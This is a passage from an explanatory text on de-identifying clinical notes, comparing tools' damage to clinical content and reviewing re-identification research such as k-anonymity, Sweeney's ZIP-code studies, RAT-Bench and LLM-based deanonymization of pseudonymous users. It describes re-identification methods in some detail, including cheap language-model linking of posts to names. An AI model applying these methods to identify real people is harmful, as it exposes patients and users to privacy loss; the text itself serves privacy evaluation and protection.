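Tools meant to keep the clinical content often damage it. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several tools over 2,000 discharge summaries from Boston and 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta, Canada. They had replaced the original identifiers in both collections with invented ones. For each of three tools, a computer scientist and a physician examined 500 words per collection that the tool had wrongly removed or changed, and judged whether each error altered the clinical content, for instance by dropping a dose or the word "stop" from "stop smoking".

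The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of harmful errors in the sample by the tool's total number of wrong removals.

| Collection | Tool | Wrong removals | Share that altered clinical content | Estimated clinical words lost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta letters | Deidentify, adapted to local formats | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| Alberta letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
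| Alberta letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Boston summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |
| Boston summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |
| Boston summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |

The language model Llama 3.3 probably deleted the least clinical content from the Alberta letters because it made so few wrong removals, although a larger share of them were clinical than for the other two tools. Most of the other tools' errors were removals of details about doctors and clinics, which the researchers had decided to keep. Under that rule, ClinicalBERT's precision was 20% on the full set of letters. It was 49% on 100 of the letters when the team counted such details as identifiers.

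Physicians rated 68% to 87% of the clinical changes as serious, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Nobody should use the de-identified copy to treat patients, so the changes are more likely to mislead researchers and people who train software on the notes. For example, removing the word "stop" can turn a record of advice to stop smoking into a record of advice to smoke.

These results make the retention scores of 98% or more that Zambare and colleagues obtained from a language model less reassuring. When Aghakasiri and colleagues checked a judge of this kind against human decisions on a small set of notes, it missed 14% to 46% of the clinical changes, depending on the tool and the collection. There can also be a fair number of errors even when the percentage is high. Their judge compares 20-word pieces, and an average Boston summary has about 76 of them, so a score of 98% would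 still mean one or two damaged pieces per summary.

An older way of measuring the damage did much worse. It uses a model to predict ICD codes from each note before and after de-identification, and treats any difference as lost content. Across the tools, its scores correlated with human judgements at −0.34 on the Alberta letters and 0.04 on the Boston summaries, compared with 0.78 and 0.40 for the language model. Codes leave out much of what a doctor would want to know, so deleting a test result, a previous operation or the patient's job seldom changes them.

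Aghakasiri and colleagues suggest adding a second stage that checks whether each item is clinically important before the software removes it. They have not tested this. In the Houston experiment, precision rose only slightly with a list of clinical items to keep.

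## Indirect identifiers that identify a person in combination

Besides its clinical content, a de-identified note usually keeps facts about the patient's life, such as a job, a family quarrel, an accident, a drinking habit, a tattoo or a prison term. Most of these facts are true of many people, and a tool that follows the Safe Harbor list doesn't remove them. A few identify someone on their own, as Ruth Marsh's job as the airport's falconer probably does. More often, several facts that are each true of thousands of people are together true of only one.

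### Multiplying the facts

Suppose an editor deletes the diagnosis from Ruth Marsh's note and changes "falconer at the county airport" to "airport worker". Another note in the file mentions that the patient is a woman. A reader can still learn that a 58-year-old woman who works at the airport was hurt when the rodeo grandstand collapsed. Assuming that she lives in the county, which has 200,000 residents, the reader can estimate how many residents fit this description by multiplying the population by the share of people who match each detail.

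| Fact | Share of residents | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the county | – | 200,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |
| Aged 58 | 1 in 80 | 1,250 |
| Works at the airport | 1 in 100 | 12.5 |
| Hurt in the grandstand collapse | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0125 |

The last figure is the number of residents who would fit the whole description by chance. Ruth Marsh fits it, and the chance that anyone else does too is only about 1%.

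This multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, so that knowing one does not change the odds of another, but real facts are often related. Suppose the airport had given its staff free tickets to the rodeo, and 40 of the 200 people hurt worked there. If half of those 40 are women and one in 50 is aged 58, the expected number of matches is 40 × 1/2 × 1/50, or 0.4, which is 32 times the first estimate. The chance that somebody else fits the description rises to about one in three.

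A combination of facts can also be rarer than multiplying their separate frequencies would suggest. In a table of 12 patients in Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), six are white and five are women. If race and sex were independent, we would expect two or three white women, but there is only one. Sweeney also describes a Chicago ZIP code (the US postcode) that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. A 40-year-old patient from there would stand out, although being 40 or living in Chicago is not unusual. Nobody can work out how rare a combination is from the separate facts alone, so Sweeney recommends checking it against the whole population.

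The facts that identify a patient can be spread across several notes. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025), a study of clinical text held for research, describes six kinds of indirect risk that often overlapped within and across documents. Patients who frequently used health services were easier to identify, presumably because each visit adds facts to their file.

### Hiding in a group of five

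Computer scientists use *k*-anonymity to measure how easily a combination of details can identify someone. A person is *k*-anonymous if at least *k* − 1 other people share the same details. With *k* = 5, someone who knows all the details still has at least five candidates, so a random guess among them has at most a one in five chance of being right.

For published data, a common minimum group size is five (*k* = 5). *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites recommendations of this size from England's health service, Singapore's privacy regulator and a framework issued by Australia's national science agency. The UN's humanitarian office is stricter and accepts a re-identification risk of at most 5%, which corresponds to groups of at least 20.

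The usual way to reach the target is to make details vaguer or delete them. On the first set of assumptions, the hospital could keep Ruth Marsh's age and "airport worker" if it deleted the accident, because about 12 women would fit. If it kept the accident and deleted the job, only one or two women would fit, so it would also have to change "58" to a ten-year age band to reach about 12. It could not keep both the job and the accident, because even with the age band the expected number of matching women would be about 0.1.

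*k*-anonymity works best on a table, where a hospital can list the columns that an outsider might know and count the rows that match. A clinical note has no columns, and any sentence in it might contain something that a neighbour knows. *k*-anonymity also does not stop a reader from learning something about the whole group. If five patients match what the reader knows and all five have the same illness, the reader learns the patient's illness without knowing which of the five the patient is.

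### Postcode, birth date and sex

In a 2000 paper, Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Using town instead of ZIP code lowered the figure to 53%, and using county lowered it to 18%.

Sweeney had already used this kind of match in 1997 to find the health records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous medical data. The match used ZIP code, birth date and sex. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost $20 and gave those three details with the names and addresses of 54,805 voters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* recounts the case.

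Sweeney's 87% estimate was probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Sweeney's paper did not give enough detail for Golle to be certain why the results differed, but Golle suspected that the 1990 census had published ages within each ZIP code only in five-year bands.

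The census gives the number of people of each sex and age in a ZIP code but not their birthdays, so Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. In a ZIP code with 160 women of the same age, the chance that a particular woman shares her birthday with none of the others is then (364/365)¹⁵⁹, or about 65%. Golle's estimates for 2000 show that a less exact date of birth protects people far better.

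| What the reader knows, besides sex | Share unique within a ZIP code | Share unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The share of unique people understates the exposure somewhat, because a person whose details match those of only one neighbour is still easy to identify. When grouped by county, sex and full date of birth, 43.6% of the population fell into groups of five or fewer. Older people were more exposed, since there are fewer of them. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, 90% of people under 50 shared their details with at least 39 others in the same ZIP code.

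Safe Harbor removes the day and month of birth and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, so it almost completely blocks this match. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore argues that Sweeney's findings should not be used to condemn de-identification.

As with the Vanderbilt diagnosis codes, a unique combination of details does not always reveal a person's name. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data. Of the 579 who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, Sweeney named 241, or 42%, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Many of the other volunteers were presumably missing from the voter rolls and other public records Sweeney searched.

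### Nine kinds of indirect identifier in de-identified notes

A program can easily delete a birth date or a ZIP code. Facts such as the grandstand collapse are much harder to find because they can appear anywhere in a note and in any wording. *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people and software find them in 100 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, from which names, addresses and other listed identifiers had already been removed.

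The team defined nine categories of indirect identifier, considering several kinds of people who might snoop, including acquaintances, relatives and hospital staff. Two researchers independently marked all 100 summaries and then combined their marks, producing 6,199 spans. The team trained BERT on 75 of the summaries and tested it on the other 25.

In the table of results, "Agreement" compares the two researchers' marks before they combined them. It is twice the number of spans on which they agreed, divided by the sum of the two researchers' totals. If each marks ten spans and four match, the score is 8/20, or 0.4. The team counted two marks as agreeing if they overlapped by at least one word and had the same label.

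| Category | Example | Spans in 100 notes | Agreement | BERT's recall in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time expressions | fifth day after an operation | 4,006 | 0.89 | 97% of 1,006 |
| Care facilities and staff | nursing team | 1,421 | 0.85 | 92% of 362 |
| Family | daughter makes health decisions | 273 | 0.87 | 96% of 73 |
| Habits and lifestyle | low-salt diet | 144 | 0.88 | 86% of 35 |
| Appearance | scar behind the ear | 132 | 0.62 | 59% of 29 |
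| Circumstances | drove into a dumpster | 99 | 0.59 | 23% of 30 |
| Social, economic and criminal history | retired police officer | 59 | 0.78 | 71% of 14 |
| Other | ethnicity, language | 33 | 0.52 | 14% of 7 |
| Described identifiers | lives in a halfway house | 32 | 0.41 | 50% of 4 |
| All | | 6,199 | 0.87 | 93% of 1,560 |

A described identifier is a phrase that reveals a listed identifier without stating it. For example, "lives in a halfway house" greatly narrows down a person's address. This category also includes listed identifiers that the earlier de-identification missed.

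The overall recall of 93% is a poor measure of how well BERT finds the details that matter most for identifying a patient, because 88% of the test spans are time expressions and care facilities. Many of these, such as the hour of a blood test, would be little help. BERT found about 137 of the 192 spans in the other seven categories, or 71%.

BERT's recall was lowest on circumstances, apart from the seven spans labelled "other". Circumstances are among the most useful details to an outsider trying to identify someone. Baroud and colleagues point out that witnesses could recognise an accident and that other people could search the web for reports of it, as Sweeney did with newspaper stories in the Washington State study. BERT found seven of the 30 circumstances in the test, which is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 10% to 42%. Fewer than one in five of the passages it marked as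 circumstances belonged there, so a hospital that relied on it would remove a good deal of harmless text and still leave most circumstances in.

The team offers two explanations. The 75 training notes contained only about 70 circumstances, and those circumstances have little in common. One patient crashes a car, another refuses medication, and a third hits a nurse. Taggers had the same trouble with the mixed category of "other" identifiers in the Cincinnati notes.

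Seven setups using small language models did much worse than BERT, with a recall of 47% at best. They sometimes reworded the passages they were supposed to copy or returned text that was not in the note. Baroud and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because the language models had only instructions and at most three examples, while BERT had 75 marked notes. These results are poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

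In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a larger tagger, a version of RoBERTa, on the same marked notes, and it did better on some of the difficult categories. In the same test it found 11 of the 30 circumstances and five of the seven "other" spans, but only one of the four described identifiers. Its recall across the seven smaller categories was about 81%, ten percentage points higher than BERT's, but overall recall rose only from 93% to 94%.

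### When people disagree about what identifies someone

The agreement scores limit how much anyone can learn from a tool's recall. A tool that copied one of the two researchers perfectly would score 0.41 on described identifiers against the other, and nobody could say which researcher it should have copied. The combined marks provide a single standard for scoring, but two other researchers might have produced a different one.

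Some of the disagreement would do no harm in practice, because the score counts different labels for the same phrase as a disagreement even if both researchers marked the phrase for removal. For example, a patient who "lives in prison" belongs under described identifiers, because the phrase hints at an address, but a patient who has been in prison belongs under criminal history. The taggers were scored the same way, so their rate of removal may be somewhat higher than their recall.

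Other disagreements are about what identifies a person at all. In *MultiGraSCCo*, Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark indirect identifiers in 63 German clinical texts, whose details a doctor had already made fictional. Overall agreement was 0.83, but it was 0.61 for circumstances and 0.33 for social, economic and criminal history, a category with only 14 spans. The team had to keep rewriting the definitions. It decided to count being a student as an occupation and to limit appearance to permanent features that a passer-by would notice, which ruled out a diagnosis of obesity. When in doubt, it marked the text, including every "today" and "tomorrow".

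Annotators rarely have this trouble with names and dates. When a different team earlier marked the listed identifiers in the same German texts, its agreement was about 0.97, though on a different scale. The two Oxford clinicians disagreed only when one of them had overlooked a word, which a second reader can correct. But additional readers can't settle whether "refuses medication" identifies somebody, because the answer depends on who might read the note and what they already know.

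A hospital that wants software to remove indirect identifiers therefore has to decide first what counts as one, and a tool trained under one set of definitions will score worse when tested under another. Even when the definitions are fixed, indirect identifiers are harder for software to detect. *MultiGraSCCo* translated the German texts into nine other languages and trained taggers on each version. On a score that combines recall and precision, the same multilingual model reached 0.92 to 0.94 on the listed identifiers and 0.74 to 0.77 on indirect ones, depending on the language.

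### Breaking up the combination

A tool can protect a patient without finding every indirect identifier. Deleting only the accident from the earlier multiplication put Ruth Marsh back into a group of about 12. *DP-IPI* tested this idea on admission notes from the same Boston hospital, using its RoBERTa tagger to find indirect identifiers and a second model to replace each word in them with a randomly chosen alternative.

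The team then simulated an attack.

1. A language model read each original note and wrote a biography of 50 to 100 words from it, covering the patient's job, family, habits, appearance, legal history and any accident. It left out medical facts.
2. A classifier learned which biography belonged to which patient.
3. The language model wrote new biographies from the altered notes, and the classifier tried to match each one to the right patient.

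After ordinary de-identification alone, the classifier picked the right patient out of 50 in 99.6% of cases and out of 500 in 99.3%. After the rewriting, it succeeded in 26% to 28% of cases with 50 patients and 8% to 14% with 500. Models that predicted diagnoses, procedures and deaths from the notes worked almost as well after the rewriting as before it.

This is a large improvement, even though the tagger missed nearly two-thirds of the circumstances in the earlier test. The risk is still far above that of guessing, which would succeed in 2% of cases with 50 patients and 0.2% with 500.

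Both the 99% and the improvement are probably higher than they would be in practice. The attacker's biographies came from the notes, so the attacker knew exactly what the doctor had written, whereas a neighbour would know only some of those facts, along with others not in the note. The biographies also left out medical facts and covered much the same kinds of detail as the tagger was trained to find, so the test could not detect any risk from the diagnoses that remained in the notes.

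The replacements can also remove information that researchers need. In the team's invented example, a patient's upcoming court date became a postponed one, and 6 years of unemployment became 16 decades of dissatisfaction. A researcher studying the effect of job loss on health could not use that note.

### RAT-Bench

Recall counts every missed detail equally, but a missed birth date is much more dangerous than a missed marital status. RAT-Bench, a test by Krčo and colleagues, instead measures how many people remain identifiable after a tool has processed the texts.

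1. They chose five of nine indirect identifiers at random: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship.
2. They looked in a public sample of US census records for a person whose five details would almost certainly single them out in the whole country. The sample gives only ages, so the researchers made up the day and month of birth.
3. They invented matching direct identifiers, such as a name typical of the person's birth year, and picked one of them to go into the text.
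4. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, wrote a conversation that disclosed all the chosen details. It was a doctor's appointment, a chat with an AI system or an online meeting.

GPT-4.1 wrote the details in three ways. In the plain version, a person might say "I am divorced". The non-standard version might include "I'm not married any more" or a phone number with hesitations in the middle. In the implied version, the person mentions that things changed after a split with a partner. This version contained no direct identifiers, because a phone number can hardly be implied. Each of the 100 people had a text of every type.

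The researchers ran 12 tools on the texts. Six, including Presidio and Microsoft's Azure service, were detectors that look for names and other predefined types of information. One replaced words at random. The other five were language models following one of two published sets of instructions.

GPT-4.1 then acted as the attacker and guessed each detail from the processed text. If it recovered a direct identifier, the researchers set the risk at 100%. Otherwise, they used the indirect identifiers it had guessed correctly to estimate the chance that a person in the US population who matched them would be the right one. They counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above 20%, which corresponds to *k* = 5.

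The table gives the share of people re-identified, so lower is better. The last three rows concern a separate tool, which is described below.

| Treatment of the text | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's instructions | 26% | 58% | 19% |
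| Iterative tool, all 15 details listed | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative tool, 5 of the 15 listed | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Iterative tool, Presidio's own list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

In the plain texts, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, because the tools had usually removed the direct one. They removed many dates of birth, and some removed states and races, but they seldom removed more than a fifth of the other kinds of indirect identifier. In the non-standard texts, many tools, especially the detectors, also missed direct identifiers. Presidio and Scrubadub, both detectors, did much worse on these texts than on the plain ones.

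The implied details helped the attacker much less, and the tools reduced re-identification only slightly, from 32% of people without any tool to 28% on average after processing.

Azure scored well, but it also deleted a great deal of harmless text, including the word "patient". Some of its deletions were odd. When one speaker described working as a "gaming services worker", Azure deleted "worker" and left "gaming services", so the job was still clear. GliNER, another detector, deleted "Montana" from a sentence about where a person lived but left it in a remark about Montana winters.

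Adding indirect identifiers raised the re-identification risk for every tool the team tried. When texts contained nine plainly written indirect identifiers and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of the people whose texts Presidio had processed.

These percentages do not apply to ordinary people or ordinary documents. The researchers deliberately chose people who were easy to single out, which is why the attacker succeeded with every unprocessed plain text. GPT-4.1 wrote the texts to disclose the details, so they disclose more than most real conversations. Where no direct identifier survived, "re-identified" means only that few Americans share the recovered details, not that anyone has named the person.

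The choice of attacker may instead lead to an underestimate of the risk, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and a stronger one could infer more from the same text. The researchers also tried newer OpenAI models, but GPT-5, for example, often refused to guess personal details. Someone who wanted to identify a person would use a model that did not refuse. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the percentages, since all the tools were tested on the same texts against the same attacker, and their ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20% threshold.

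### Lists that leave something out

The last three rows of the table are about an iterative anonymiser, in which a language model guesses a person's details from the text, rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, and repeats both steps. Someone has to give the model a list of the details to protect.

When its list included all 15 kinds of detail in the test, this tool did far better on the plain texts than any of the other 12 tools, and the attacker re-identified only 2% of people. When Krčo and colleagues gave it a random five of the 15, the risk rose to 44%, the same as the average for the other tools. With the general list that comes with Presidio, the risk was 56%. Adding ten unnecessary kinds of detail to the full list raised the risk on the plain texts only to 8%, so a list that is too long is safer than one that is too short.

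A smaller test on 50 people showed a similar pattern with ordinary instructions to a language model. Anthropic's instructions ask the model to remove "personally identifying information" and mention names, phone numbers and addresses. Adding all 15 kinds of detail to these instructions reduced the share of people re-identified from plain texts from 30% to 14%, while adding only the six direct identifiers did not help. Also instructing the model to summarize each conversation in at most two sentences gave the lowest share, 4% for both plain and non-standard texts, but left hardly anything of the original to study.

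Software can remove most indirect identifiers if the list of details to remove is fixed and matches the text. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a tool built for Greek clinical notes, reports that the tool removed 2,781 of 2,977 indirect identifiers (93%) and kept about 99% of the clinical abbreviations. The evaluators had decided in advance which details the tool had to remove.

No list of categories can cover everything patients tell their doctors. The annotators of the German texts had 12 specific categories to choose from, including languages, family, hobbies and details about places, but one detail in the 63 texts, a six-week cruise that kept a patient from an appointment, fitted none of them.

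## What can be inferred from the wording that remains

An annotator can mark an indirect identifier, such as the cruise or the falconer's job, because it appears in the text. A contextual cue lets a reader infer a fact that is unstated or has been deleted. For example, "Cannot yet carry a hawk on her left fist" would be a cue to Ruth Marsh's job, although it describes only a physical limitation.

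A stated pregnancy is both an indirect identifier and a cue, because the patient is almost certainly female and between about 15 and 50 years old, whether or not the note gives her sex and age. Safe Harbor lets both details stay, so this inference reveals little that the rule protects. The phrase "on the local news" in the fictional note reveals more, because a reader can use it to find a town and a date that Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove.

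### Facts that no single word carries

Readers can still infer a deleted fact if the remaining words imply it. Mentioning an anti-rejection drug can reveal a transplant, and mentioning a midwife or a 20-week scan can reveal a pregnancy even after a tool has deleted "pregnant". A thorough tool could remove these words too, since each is revealing by itself.

A fact is much harder to hide when it can be inferred only from a combination of details. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a medical exam question about a woman who is 16 weeks pregnant. Her blood tests show low alpha-fetoprotein, low estriol, high human chorionic gonadotropin and high inhibin A. Any one of these results could have an ordinary explanation, such as a wrong estimate of how far along the pregnancy is. Together they form the classic screening pattern for Down's syndrome in the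 fetus.

This suspicion comes from the names of four routine tests and the words "increased" or "decreased". None of them is a diagnosis, so an annotator has no obvious span to mark. If software deletes one result, the other three still support the same suspicion, and if it deletes all four, it removes the reason for the consultation. This may be why the tools in RAT-Bench barely reduced re-identification from details that the texts only implied.

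### How much information survives a commercial tool

Xin and colleagues measured how much a reader could still learn about a person from de-identified text, whereas most tests of de-identification check whether particular words are gone. One of their two collections, MedQA, consists of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, most of which open with a short patient description. The other, WildChat, consists of real conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT.

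The measurement had two stages, linking and scoring:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each original record into single claims, such as "She does not drink alcohol".
2. The researchers picked three claims at random to stand for what an outsider already knew about the person, and had them reworded.
3. For the linking stage, a search program compared each reworded claim with the claims in all the processed records. It chose the record that matched most often.
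4. For the scoring stage, the language model checked the original claims against the linked record. It rated each claim as the same, similar or unsupported.

A claim rated "same" counts as fully available, a similar one as half available and an unsupported one as protected. If six of a record's ten claims are the same, two are similar and two are unsupported, 70% of its information is still available.

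After Microsoft's Azure service removed the identifiers it recognised from the exam descriptions, 74% of the information was still available. The figure was 82% when the researchers replaced Llama with the stronger GPT-4o.

The 74% is the average share of a record's content that someone could recover by starting with a particular person and three facts about them, not a re-identification rate. The linking rate, which is how often the search found the right record, comes closer to one. It was 79% after Azure had processed the text and 92% for untouched text.

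Even the linking rate is based on an unusually well-informed outsider. In one case, the three clues were that a patient's knee fluid contained 6% lymphocytes and that the hospital had sent it for two further tests, details a neighbour would not know. The linking rate after Azure was 62% when the clues were the first three claims in each record, which usually give the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It was 82% when the clues were the last three claims, which are often test results.

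The exam descriptions are also an odd test for a tool that removes identifiers, because they describe no real patients and exam writers have no reason to include a home address or a record number. Most of what remained was clinical content that anyone sharing medical text would want to keep.

Untouched text scored only 85%, because the search sometimes chose the wrong record and the scoring was imperfect. The three clues alone gave a score of 20%. Azure lowered the score by 11 points, from 85% to 74%, within an effective range of 20% to 85%.

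Most of those 11 points probably came from failed links. If a wrongly linked record reveals only as much as the clues do (20%), the correctly linked records revealed about 91% of their content when untouched and 88% after Azure. The tool made records somewhat harder to find but hid very little in those the search found.

Xin and colleagues also show that counting shared words is a poor way to measure privacy, because it misses clues that have been reworded. A measure based on word overlap rated the Azure records as 73% protected and the untouched records as 71%.

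### What stronger protection costs

The researchers tried several alternatives to deleting identifiers. To measure how useful the processed descriptions were, they asked a language model to answer the exam questions from them. The model answered 69% correctly with the original description and 44% with none, so the description raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points. GPT-4o also rated the quality of each text, mainly its coherence, from 1 to 5.

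| Treatment of the exam descriptions | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Azure removes identifiers | 74% | 67% | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o removes personal details, then paraphrases | 67% | 67% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o guesses personal details, then rewrites to block the guesses | 47% | 62% | 3.05 |
| A detector finds personal disclosures and a model makes them vaguer | 45% | 62% | 2.84 |
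| A model trained on the records writes new ones | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
| The same, with weak differential privacy (ε = 1,024) | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |
| The same, with strict differential privacy (ε = 3) | 8% | 41% | 2.04 |

The guess-and-rewrite method works like the iterative anonymiser in RAT-Bench. Here it looked for eight details, including age, job and place of birth, none of them medical. It cut the linking rate from 92% to 54%, so a good part of its protection came from making records harder to find. That is a sensible way to protect notes whose clinical content has to stay, but it lost 7 of the 25 points that the description was worth.

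A model that writes new records breaks the direct link between a record and a patient, because no new record corresponds to any one original. Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, and gave it each exam question and its answer, and it wrote a new patient to fit. The 48% for this method probably overstates the harm. In one example, the search linked an original patient, a 56-year-old woman with an infected artificial knee, to an invented 42-year-old woman with a swollen knee. The researchers list "middle-aged woman" and "right knee problem" as leaked information. An outsider who believed the invented record would have learned little that the exam question did not already suggest.

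Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence what a program produces. Roughly, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stricter protection. With ε = 3, the factor is about 20. With ε = 1,024, it has 445 digits, which amounts to no guarantee. Yet even this setting cut the available information from 48% to 10%. The training method limits each record's influence and adds random noise, and the model probably learned very little from any record.

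The resulting text was useless for the exam, as the language model answered 41% to 42% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than with no description of the patient. One record produced with ε = 3 lists no abnormalities on physical examination, then lists widespread tenderness and a mass in the abdomen. Xin and colleagues stress that these results come from one method and do not show that differential privacy must fail on text. A newer model than GPT-2 might well do better.

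Stronger protection reduced usefulness less in the chat logs. Azure again left 74% of the information available, while the guess-and-rewrite method left 54%. The clues alone revealed 35%. The researchers measured usefulness by checking whether the mix of conversation types, such as requests for code or personal advice, stayed the same. The guess-and-rewrite method scored 0.92 out of 1, no worse than the untouched conversations. This test is undemanding, but it fits what many people want from chat logs, since a company studying how people use a chatbot seldom needs to know that a particular user has kidney disease.

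### Facts about everyone in the text

A clinical note can also reveal things about people other than the patient. If a patient has Huntington's disease, one of the patient's parents very probably carried the gene, because the disease is nearly always inherited. Safe Harbor covers relatives' names but not such inferences.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, measured how well anonymisation protects everyone a text mentions. They tested it on 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which mention about four people each, and 151 short, artificially generated online posts. Annotators listed what a reader could infer about each person from the original text, covering 15 kinds of fact such as name, sex, age, nationality, education and occupation. After an anonymisation tool had processed the text, the language model Claude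 Sonnet 4.5 listed the people it could still distinguish and guessed the same facts about each.

The protection rate is the share of facts that the model failed to recover. Suppose a text mentions three people with four, two and three facts. The model recovers two facts about the first person and one about the second, and does not detect the third. It has recovered three of the nine facts, so the protection rate is 67%. A vague but correct guess, such as "California" for Los Angeles, counts as half a recovered fact.

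A trained tagger masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers in the judgments and 92% of the indirect ones, but it protected only 33% of the facts. Some of the annotators' examples show why. One judgment mentions "the President of the Fourth Section", and anyone who knows the court will infer that this person is a judge. Another mentions a lawyer practising in the Turkish city of Mersin. Turkish lawyers need a law degree, so the reader can infer the lawyer's education.

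Those examples also show that many of the unprotected facts are harmless. Sex, occupation, education and official position make up 43% of the facts in the judgments, and many of them concern judges, lawyers and government representatives doing their jobs. The score gives a judge's law degree the same weight as an applicant's name. The 33% compares with about 12% for a tool that changed nothing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered only roughly 88% of the facts from the original judgments.

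The methods that protected the most facts in the judgments scored lower on readability and preserved meaning than the tagger, whose output scored 0.87 out of 1. Google's Gemma 3, which paraphrased the whole text, protected 68% of the facts but scored 0.54. GPT-4.1, which was told to find and redact eight broad categories of information, protected 67% and scored 0.75.

Tools that focus on one person can leave others less protected. Oh and colleagues tested a guess-and-rewrite method that tried to protect only the applicant in each judgment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, the method protected 47% of the applicant's facts but 36% of the facts about everyone, including the applicant. The pattern reversed in the online posts. Changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" protects both the writer and Lisa, because a short post about one person's life seldom includes facts about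 others that are unrelated to the writer.

None of the texts was clinical and none of the 15 kinds of fact was medical, so the percentages do not transfer to hospital notes. However, the tools protected the judgments (about 3,900 characters on average) less well than the posts (260 on average), except when models only paraphrased the text. Oh and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since a longer text gives a reader more cues. A patient's complete file is usually far longer than a judgment, so it may be even harder to protect.

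### Matching text to a public profile

An outsider who infers facts about a person still needs a source that links those facts to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could make this link for people who write online under pseudonyms.

Recall and precision here count links to people, and the software could decline to answer when it was unsure.

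The study's best-known figure, up to 68% recall at 90% precision, is for matching one online profile with another. In one test, the software received people's LinkedIn profiles, searched 1,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, and found the right account for 68% of people. With 89,000 accounts to search, recall fell only to 55%.

In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues had a language model delete names, web links and account names from summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A second model with web access then tried to name the users. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

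Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to identify than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. Success also depended heavily on what people had written. When the researchers repeated the naming test on 36 people who had posted on a careers forum, the model named only nine. Many of those posts discussed software jobs in general terms. In a matching test based on film discussions, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

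The test closest to ordinary de-identification used interviews with scientists about their work, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. From 33 transcripts in which scientists described past research, the software gave 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them to be right but could not confirm this with the scientists. People also describe their own jobs and projects at length in chat logs, so publishing those logs may carry a similar risk.

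#### How far this applies to clinical notes

A LinkedIn page and a Hacker News account overlap because the same person has written about the same career in both. A clinical note has no such counterpart, because a doctor writes it, mostly about symptoms and treatment, and no public website lists patients with their scan results. To identify the patient, an outsider would have to rely on details in the note about the patient's life outside the hospital, such as a job, a family or an accident.

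Some patients make their illnesses public by discussing them on forums, raising money for treatment or appearing in the news, as Sweeney's patients in Washington State did. For part of their study, Lermen and colleagues told a language model to keep Reddit posts that gave evidence of a person's lasting traits, and their examples included posts in diabetes and coeliac disease forums. Somebody who has written about Erdheim-Chester disease under a real name would be far easier to find than Ruth Marsh's neighbour with a sprained ankle.

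Most patients will have no matching profile, however, and this makes an outsider's guesses much less reliable. Let π be the share of notes whose patient has a profile in the outsider's collection. For those patients, the software picks the right profile with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability *m*. For the other patients, it wrongly picks somebody with probability *f*. Then:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

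When π is small, nearly all the notes belong to patients without a profile, and even a tiny *f* can produce more wrong links than right ones. Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their software could still link 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. That would require an *f* of at most about one in a million.

The researchers measured *f* on only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the software made no wrong links among them, the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The estimate for when matches are rare is therefore very uncertain, and an outsider with a file of hospital notes would be in that situation. The other results are better evidence about an outsider who already has good reason to think that a particular person is in the file.

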